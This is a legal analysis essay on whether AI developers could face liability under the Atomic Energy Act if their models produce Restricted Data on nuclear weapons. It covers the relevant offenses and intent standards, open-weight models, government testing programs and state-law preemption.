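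## Could a developer break the law if its model produced Restricted Data?

A developer probably would not break the law if its model produced Restricted Data (RD) by accident. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate RD, but the serious offenses require an intent to cause harm or a reason to expect it. A developer whose model unexpectedly produced RD would usually have neither. Its position would be much worse if an official had already told it that a particular answer was dangerous. No one appears to have prosecuted or sued an AI developer under the Act, so judges have yet to test the arguments about how it applies to AI.

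### The offenses

The main offense, *Communication of Restricted Data* (42 U.S.C. 2274), applies to anyone who has or controls RD, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates, transmits or discloses it to someone else. Separate offenses cover people who acquire RD (*Receipt of Restricted Data*, 42 U.S.C. 2275) and people with ties to the government who disclose it (42 U.S.C. 2277).

| Offense | Who can commit it | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
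|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating RD, 2274(a) | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating RD, 2274(b) | Anyone | Reason to believe someone will use the data in either of those ways | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring RD, 2275 | Anyone | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| Disclosing RD, 2277 | Present and former federal employees, troops, contractors and licensees, and the employees of those contractors and licensees | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data are RD and the recipient is unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

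Section 2274(b) matters most here because an ordinary AI company does not intend to arm a foreign state. Section 2277 requires no expectation of harm, but it carries no prison term. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for communicating or acquiring RD. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the Act (section 2280). The government used this power against *The Progressive*.

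### Is a chatbot's answer a communication by the company?

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the instructions together from public sources. They think there is a "high chance" of liability in that case. They also say that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs.

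A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers probably does communicate the text, because it sends the text to the user and "transmits" is a broad word. The company could object that section 2274 covers only people who already have the information they disclose, whereas the model had only just composed it. That defense seems weak, because the text exists on the company's servers, if only for a moment, before the user sees it.

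Merely offering a chatbot that could produce RD is different. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses a similar problem in export law, where the Commerce Department has said that "potential access" to controlled information does not count as releasing it. Users have at most potential access to outputs a model has not yet produced. A court might apply that reasoning to the Atomic Energy Act, but it would not have to.

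The claim of a "high chance" of liability is harder to defend because it leaves out most of what a prosecutor would have to prove about the developer's state of mind.

### Does a public warning show reason to believe?

Zhang and Henderson argue that developers' own statements are evidence that they had reason to believe their models could cause harm. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson note that once Judge Warren had found the magazine's article harmful, he more or less assumed the magazine had reason to believe it would be. If another judge did the same, a developer that had publicly predicted the danger would find it hard to deny that it had reason to believe harm could follow.

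I think this is the weakest part of their case. Section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that "such data" will be used harmfully, meaning the particular data the accused disclosed. Anthropic's warning covered several kinds of risk but did not identify any nuclear fact that Claude could state correctly. By contrast, the Energy Department had contacted the editors of *The Progressive* about a specific article.

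The Supreme Court has also read very similar words in the Espionage Act more strictly than Warren read those in the Atomic Energy Act. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), it said that requiring intent or reason to believe meant the accused must have acted in bad faith. A company that announces a risk and builds safeguards against it hardly seems to be acting in bad faith. If announcing a risk made a developer guilty, developers would be safest saying nothing.

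A general warning could still weaken a developer's defense somewhat at trial, because executives could not claim that the possibility had never occurred to them. The warning would matter more if the model had also given detailed and plausible answers on a secret subject in internal tests, although a company without cleared staff might not know whether those answers were right.

### Can the weights themselves be secret?

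Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, might be "born secret" if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from it. That status might apply to the whole model or only to the weights that hold the information. They think perhaps only the model's outputs would be RD if the developer can keep it from revealing the secrets.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A model's weights are in electronic form, but whether they contain or reveal a secret depends on how the model arrives at its answer. If the model has memorized a leaked document and recites it on request, the weights contain the document much as a compressed file would. If the model works the secret out from ordinary physics, the weights are more like a physics textbook,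 which does not become classified merely because a clever reader could derive a secret from it.

Most real cases would fall between the two. Developers cannot reliably tell from the weights whether a model remembers a fact or derives it. Identifying the few parameters that Zhang and Henderson say might be secret on their own would be even harder.

The definitions also offer little basis for distinguishing open models from hosted ones. A secret document remains secret when its owner locks it in a safe. Likewise, if memorized RD makes open weights secret, it makes a hosted model's weights secret too, and the company's own engineers would need Q clearances to work on them. The distinction makes more sense when applied to disclosure, since a company that keeps its weights private has not communicated them to the public.

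The regulations define classified information as information that someone has "determined" to be RD. Under that wording, model weights could contain RD without being classified matter if nobody had yet made that determination. This would not settle a criminal case, because section 2274 refers to Restricted Data and does not depend on how the regulations define classified information.

The First Amendment complicates any attempt to stop publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

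### Does the government need the Secretary's signature first?

A developer could argue that its model's output was privately generated and that the Secretary of Energy had never signed a decision to classify it. The government would answer that Congress defined RD in the Act and that a department's rule cannot narrow a criminal statute. It could add that the output repeated a secret the government already had.

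The missing signature should help a defendant charged over past outputs. Courts are reluctant to punish people who could not have known that their conduct was criminal, and a developer could fairly say that it had relied on the department's own procedure. The lack of a signature would be a much smaller obstacle to an injunction, because the Secretary could sign and the Attorney General could sue on the same day.

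The rule may not cover AI output. It applies to information "privately generated by persons in the United States", and a lawyer could argue about whether the user, the company or nobody generated a chatbot's answer. If nobody did, the department might say that the Director of the Office of Classification can decide the matter in the ordinary way. A machine's output would then have less protection than the same words from a citizen, which the department probably did not intend.

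### The same result from two kinds of model

Suppose a user asks a model to compare several public, unclassified papers, and the model combines their findings into a statement that the department's classification guides list as RD.

If the model runs on the company's servers, the company has probably transmitted RD. It has probably not committed a crime, because no one there had seen the statement and nothing about the exchange gave the company reason to believe that someone would use the data against the United States. The user may well have been a graduate student.

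If an Energy Department official contacted the company about that answer, the company could block it and would have strong reason to, because anyone there who knowingly let the model keep giving it would be in nearly the same position as the editors in 1979. A judge could also order the company to install a filter, which would help. Users might find a way around the filter, but the company could keep improving it.

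With open weights, the user runs the model on their own computer, and the company never sees or sends the answer. The company communicated only the weights, so the case depends on what they contained at release. In this example, they contained the ability to read papers and reason about them, and the secret statement was produced later, on the user's computer. Classification by association would not cover the weights either, because nobody had combined the facts when the weights were released.

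The government would have a better case if the developer had trained the model on a carefully chosen library of nuclear papers, which the department might classify as a compilation. The case would be stronger still if the developer's testers had seen the model produce the statement before release, officials had told them it was dangerous, and the developer had published the weights anyway.

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its model's weights once it publishes them. An injunction against the developer would then achieve very little, and other websites might already host copies. The government would have to act before release, when it had the least evidence about what the model could do and the constitutional objection to prior restraint was strongest. After release, it could still prosecute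 for up to ten years, but only on the basis of what the developer had reason to believe when it released the model.

### What changes when a company works with the government?

A company that tests its model with the NNSA may become a contractor. The Department of Energy's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations includes a person who has signed an agreement with the federal government to perform under a "contract, license, or other agreement". An unpaid testing arrangement might qualify, depending on its terms. But that definition is for the department's regulations, and a court need not apply it to the crime in section 2277.

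Section 2277 seems to cover Anthropic because of its work for the Pentagon. The section applies to past and present contractors of any federal agency, and to any RD, whether or not it came through the contract. Anthropic's break with the government in 2026 would therefore not remove it from the section's reach. Other AI companies with federal contracts are presumably covered too. But a company would violate the section only if it disclosed the data knowingly, and an automated reply that no employee has read is not a knowing disclosure.

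Testing could also change the legal status of what the model writes. When NNSA staff elicit an answer, the government can argue that the company produced it for them, so it is no longer privately generated. An ordinary reviewer could then classify it without involving the Secretary. The regulations define information as the facts themselves "as opposed to the medium", so the same facts would presumably be RD if they appeared in a customer's conversation the next day. The company might reply that a customer had received them first, but the rule provides no way to settle that. The company may not even learn which answer the reviewers classified.

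A company can act on a finding without knowing what it is. Officials could tell it to delay a release or block a whole subject without saying why. The NNSA's nuclear risk indicators are a more refined version of this approach. However, the company cannot check a fix without asking the testers to test again.

Such a warning would also add to the company's knowledge. It would be far better evidence of "reason to believe" than a blog post about future risks, because it would come from people who know the secrets. Flags from the company's own AI classifier could have a similar effect if staff read them and did nothing. Neither section 2274 nor section 2277 gives immunity for cooperating.

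Even so, cooperation is probably safer than ignorance for a company that intends to follow the advice. Its record of asking for help and fixing problems would be good evidence against bad faith. Avoiding testing so as not to find out would protect a company less than it hoped, because "reason to believe" does not require actual belief and courts often treat willful blindness as knowledge. A company would face the most legal risk if it received a specific warning and released the model unchanged.

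### Does the Act override state AI laws?

Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may override some state laws. Their example is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable for harms including mass casualties from a nuclear weapon built with information their models supplied. They argue that Congress already regulates nuclear information through the Act and that the Act has no clause preserving state law, so federal law may leave no room for state regulation of nuclear information.

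The Supreme Court's nuclear cases suggest a narrower result. In 1983 the Court held that only the federal government regulates nuclear safety, but it let California block new reactors for economic reasons. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although the state could not have regulated the plant's safety directly. The Act also has a clause preserving some state power for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, but the clause applies only to the section on cooperation with the states.

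Under these precedents, a state could not run its own classification system or decide who may see RD. Laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause, or that impose a general duty to assess catastrophic risks, are closer to *Silkwood* and have a reasonable chance of surviving. A state that required a developer to publish detailed results from testing its model on nuclear topics would create a direct conflict with federal law, because the developer might have to disclose RD to comply. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, largely avoids this by letting developers redact what they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law.

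### Where can a small developer get an answer?

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone may write to the Director of the Office of Classification with a question about the department's policies and procedures. The Director tries to reply within 60 days, and the department may not retaliate against anyone for asking. A developer could use this process to ask how the rules apply to model weights, but it does not guarantee a ruling on a particular model.

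A developer that thought its model might contain RD would also need the department's review before releasing it, and no reviewer could read every answer a model might give. The developer might hesitate to ask, because *The Progressive* faced a lawsuit nine days after sending the department an article to check. If the developer skipped the review, the regulations provide only for administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand or dismissal, unless the violation leads to misclassified information. Those sanctions mean little to a company with no government ties, but skipping the review could later look like bad faith.

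The federal testing program that President Trump ordered in June 2026 does not give developers an official assessment of their models' nuclear answers. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not name the Energy Department among the agencies that design the program. A small model with modest hacking skills could fall below the threshold and still reveal too much about nuclear weapons.

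An earlier policy came closer. In 2024 President Biden directed the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of AI models for nuclear risks, including tests that used RD. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced that a new memorandum had rescinded and replaced Biden's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new memorandum involves the Secretary of Energy in helping industry secure data centers and AI technology, possibly through joint testing. This could allow nuclear evaluations, but it doesn't entitle a small developer to one.

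The details of the June program are secret. The administration finalized it in August, but in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the program covered and who could see the rules. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes.

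Conner also doubts that the program is voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, recounts that OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. Those disputes were about hacking, but officials worried about nuclear secrets could try the same approach, which would spare them from proving in court that any particular answer was RD.

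Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for nuclear risk and a clear process for evaluating models against them. They say private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but will not help the smaller ones whose models are catching up. For now, a small developer's clearest option is to write to the Office of Classification without including the suspected secret in the letter.
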